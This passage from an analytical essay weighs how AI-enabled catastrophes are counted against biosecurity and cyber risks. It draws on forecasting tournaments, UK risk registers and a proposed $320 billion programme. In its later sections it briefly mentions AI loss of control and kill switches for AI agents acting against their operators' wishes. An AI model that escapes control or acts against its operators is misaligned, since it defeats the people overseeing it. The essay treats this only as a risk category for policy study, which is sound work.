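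Under the tournament's wording, a catastrophe in which an AI released an engineered virus could count under both AI and pathogens. It would fit the question about pathogens, and forecasters who worked on the AI questions also mentioned engineered pathogens as a way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Adding the tournament's estimates of the two risks may therefore count some catastrophes twice.

Other events may not fit any of the questions. Biorisk experts were more worried than superforecasters about large engineered pandemics. But the experts' median forecast for the number of bioweapons attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero for both states and non-state actors, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 and 0.038. The experts' answers may be consistent if, as Williams suggests, they were thinking of a release by an AI. In the tournament, a non-state actor meant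 a person, group or organisation, so an AI acting alone might not count as either type of actor.

If a panel of experts thought there was a 30% chance that a pathogen had escaped from a laboratory, the tournament would count it as 0.3 of a leak. The fraction expresses uncertainty about whether the pathogen escaped, which better evidence could resolve. An AI-assisted attack is different because it may have required both AI and weak biosecurity, in which case no investigation could determine what fraction of it was due to AI.

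Some AI-assisted epidemics may also enter the statistics as ordinary engineered ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative expects scientists to identify an engineered organism by methods such as genetic sequencing. Those methods can show that somebody altered a virus, but they are unlikely to show whether that person asked a chatbot for advice. Proof of AI help would more likely be in a company's records or on the attacker's computer, and an open model running on a private machine might leave no company records.

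Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* shows how much the line between AI and biotechnology risks could matter. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to an AI failure. On a parallel question, they gave biotechnology 23% in March 2025. AI-enabled events would make up 25% of all catastrophes if AI helped with none of the biotechnology catastrophes, and 48% if it helped with all of them. Applied to the 33% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that Shulman and Thornley quote, these shares put the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe between 8% and 16%, with no change in the overall risk.

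*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a wider category of "AI-related" catastrophes and gives it nearly half the probability. The wider definition may explain part of the gap between this figure and Metaculus's 25%, but the post may also reflect greater worry about AI.

Some forecasters exclude events for reasons unrelated to who should pay for prevention. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) estimates the chance that a pandemic will delay the development of AGI. The paper leaves out pandemics released by an AGI because they can't delay its invention. But it suggests that progress in AI and biotechnology might raise the chance of an engineered pandemic in its forecast period from about 2% to between 4% and 12%. Its pandemic figure therefore includes any increase due to AI. A budget office that used this figure for biosecurity would include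 some unlabelled risk from AI.

### Where governments list the risk

The British government lists most emergencies by what happens to the public. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) has one entry for a national power outage and a new one for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Defence Online (2026) reports that the update adds seven risks and that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. An AI-assisted attack on the water supply would still be listed as a cyberattack.

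This makes sense for emergency services, because a hospital needs the same generators whether a voltage surge or a hacker cut off its power. The entry on power cuts therefore draws on the surge that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. The approach is less helpful for anyone deciding how much to spend on AI safety, since most of the deaths AI might cause appear under other headings.

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) says that biological risks regularly top the risk register. Righetti thinks that if AI crossed his two thresholds, epidemics caused by lone attackers would move into a more worrying category in such a register. This would look like a rise in biological risk, even though AI had caused it.

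The government treats AI itself mainly as a long-term problem. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) sorts 26 long-term risks into seven themes, with technology and cybersecurity in one and biosecurity in another. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk.

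In an earlier paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the UK Government expected generative AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. If that is right, most AI-enabled deaths do belong under existing headings. Loss of control is the main exception, because no existing biosecurity or power-grid programme is designed to prevent it.

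### What is left in the AI category

Classification can reverse the earlier comparison between AI catastrophes that leave survivors and AI-caused extinction. The first row of the table below gives the ratios from earlier, based on the tournament's forecasts for 2100 and assuming that catastrophe sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that an analyst moves AI-assisted pandemics to the biological category and AI-enabled outages to the cyber category, and that the extinction forecasts stay in the AI category because they refer mostly to loss of control.

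| Share of sub-extinction AI events moved elsewhere | Sub-extinction deaths per extinction death, superforecasters | Sub-extinction deaths per extinction death, AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.17 |
| 25% | 1.35 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Moving 15% of the sub-extinction events out of the AI category makes extinction the larger source of expected deaths in that category on the experts' forecasts. The threshold is 44% on the superforecasters' forecasts. Nobody knows what share the forecasters had in mind, so either figure is possible. Moving half of the events would remove about 28 million expected deaths from the AI category on the superforecasters' figures, but it wouldn't change anyone's risk of dying.

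Crediting more catastrophes to AI has a smaller effect than crediting fewer. If half of all catastrophes from engineered pathogens count as AI catastrophes, and the AI forecasts did not already include them, the superforecasters' ratio rises from 1.80 to 2.18. The experts' ratio falls from 1.17 to 1.12, because the biorisk experts thought that a third of the worst pandemics would end in extinction.

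Whether AI risk is mostly a risk of extinction can depend on how AI risk is defined. An analyst who assigns deaths from AI-assisted pandemics to biosecurity cannot treat the small number of remaining AI deaths as evidence that AI safeguards would prevent few deaths short of extinction. A safeguard that blocks an AI-assisted pandemic saves the same people whether the pandemic is classed as an AI risk or a biosecurity risk. It is safer to start with a particular safeguard and count the deaths it would prevent in every category.

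### How a $320 billion programme divides

Shulman and Thornley propose a US programme that would spend about $30 on biosecurity for every $1 on AI. Its costs over ten years are as follows.

| Part of the programme | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion | 55% |
| A national network that looks for new pathogens in water and wastewater | $122.4 billion | 38% |
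| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.3% |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 3% |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 3% |

These are proposed budgets, not actual government spending. The first line doubles a five-year request for $88.2 billion to cover ten years. The AI line is a round upper limit, not based on a list of projects. Its $10 billion over ten years would still be 50 times as much per year as the one AI grant that Shulman and Thornley mention, $20 million from the National Science Foundation in 2023.

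The headings don't match the causes of death very well. The AI money would pay for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding how they work, and on rules for developing them, with much of it aimed at preventing loss of control. Preventing an AI-assisted pandemic would fall mostly to the biosecurity measures, which include better methods for detecting engineered pathogens. A promise not to connect AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons appears under nuclear war, although the danger comes from AI. The programme has no line for protecting power grids or hospitals from cyberattacks, so it largely leaves out AI-enabled outages.

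Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates, in which AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk and engineered pandemics for about a sixth. The programme therefore spends $1 billion on AI for each percentage point of risk over the next century, and $100 billion on biosecurity. If half of the pandemic risk moved to the AI category, the figures would be about $0.9 billion and $200 billion. Spending per point of risk is a poor guide to whether AI is severely neglected, because vaccines and monitoring networks are expensive and also protect people from natural pandemics, which Ord's figure for engineered ones leaves out. The relevant measure is how much each extra dollar would lower the risk.

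How the credit is divided still affects which measures pass a cost-benefit test. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the whole programme's benefit is worth $646 billion. The AI measures cover their cost if they deserve at least 1.5% of the credit, and the biosecurity measures cover theirs if they deserve at least 46%. If AI and nuclear measures together deserved more than 54%, the biosecurity measures would need the added benefit of preventing smaller pandemics, such as Covid-19, to cover their cost. The estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is for all the measures together, so it doesn't show how to divide the credit.

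The tournament's participants also divided money among risks, and their answers depended on whether they were dividing extra funds or a whole budget. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of 100 additional researchers' time. They also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending on preventing catastrophes. AI again received the largest share, except in the superforecasters' final answers, which gave the most to nuclear risk. One explanation is that the superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI had received too little so far. A government can likewise believe that biosecurity should have a larger total budget than AI and still give its next dollar to AI.

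### Existing programmes or AI safeguards

The case for funding biosecurity and cyber defence first is that they save people even if AI adds little danger. The table uses the original example and changes only the number of extra deaths due to AI.

| Extra deaths per year due to AI | Prevented by removing all uplift | Prevented by halving all epidemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 800 | 800 | 1,400 |
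| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 7,000 |

The AI safeguard prevents more deaths only if AI more than doubles the original risk of 2,000 deaths a year. The second row corresponds to the central result of the 2025 laboratory trial, a factor of 1.4. At that level of uplift, the biosecurity measure is clearly better. It would also affect attackers who use no AI, including trained specialists.

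A perfect safeguard is a generous assumption as well. In the notation used earlier, the safeguard prevents more deaths than the biosecurity measure if

U / B > b / (a − b)

provided that a is greater than b. If the safeguard prevents 60% of the extra deaths instead of all of them, AI has to add five times the original risk before the safeguard does better, or 10,000 deaths a year. If it prevents only half, it never does better than a biosecurity measure that halves every risk.

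Similarly, backup power for hospitals and dialysis centres would save lives after a hurricane as well as after a cyberattack, so the money is not wasted even if AI never causes a blackout. A filter that stops an AI model from helping hackers has no such second use.

Unlike DNA screening, which addresses epidemics, or generators, which address outages, some AI safeguards can reduce several dangers at once. Suppose that AI adds 12,000 deaths a year through epidemics and, to use invented numbers, 5,000 through outages and 20,000 through loss of control. A safeguard that prevented a fifth of each would save 7,400 people a year, slightly more than the 7,000 saved by halving all epidemic risk. An analyst who counted only epidemics would credit the safeguard with 2,400.

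It is less clear how many safeguards are that broad. Filters for biology and safeguards against hacking are separate defences, and improving one need not improve the other. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) makes a similar distinction between nine strategies from RAND for keeping AI from helping people make bioweapons and kill switches for AI agents that act against their operators' wishes. A kill switch that might stop a rogue agent wouldn't stop a terrorist using an agent that follows instructions.

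A company reduces the risk of both epidemics and cyberattacks when it keeps thieves from copying a dangerous AI model or limits who can use it. These measures should get credit in every category they affect, but a filter for biology questions should get credit only for reducing the risk of epidemics.

For epidemics and outages, the next large sum is better spent on the existing programmes, because their benefits don't depend on a disputed estimate of uplift. AI money is best spent where those programmes cannot help, above all on preventing loss of control, and on broad measures such as protecting models from theft. The choice is easier for small sums, because two programmes that each remove only a tenth or a fifth of the risk save mostly different people. A government can therefore test each one separately and fund both if they pass.
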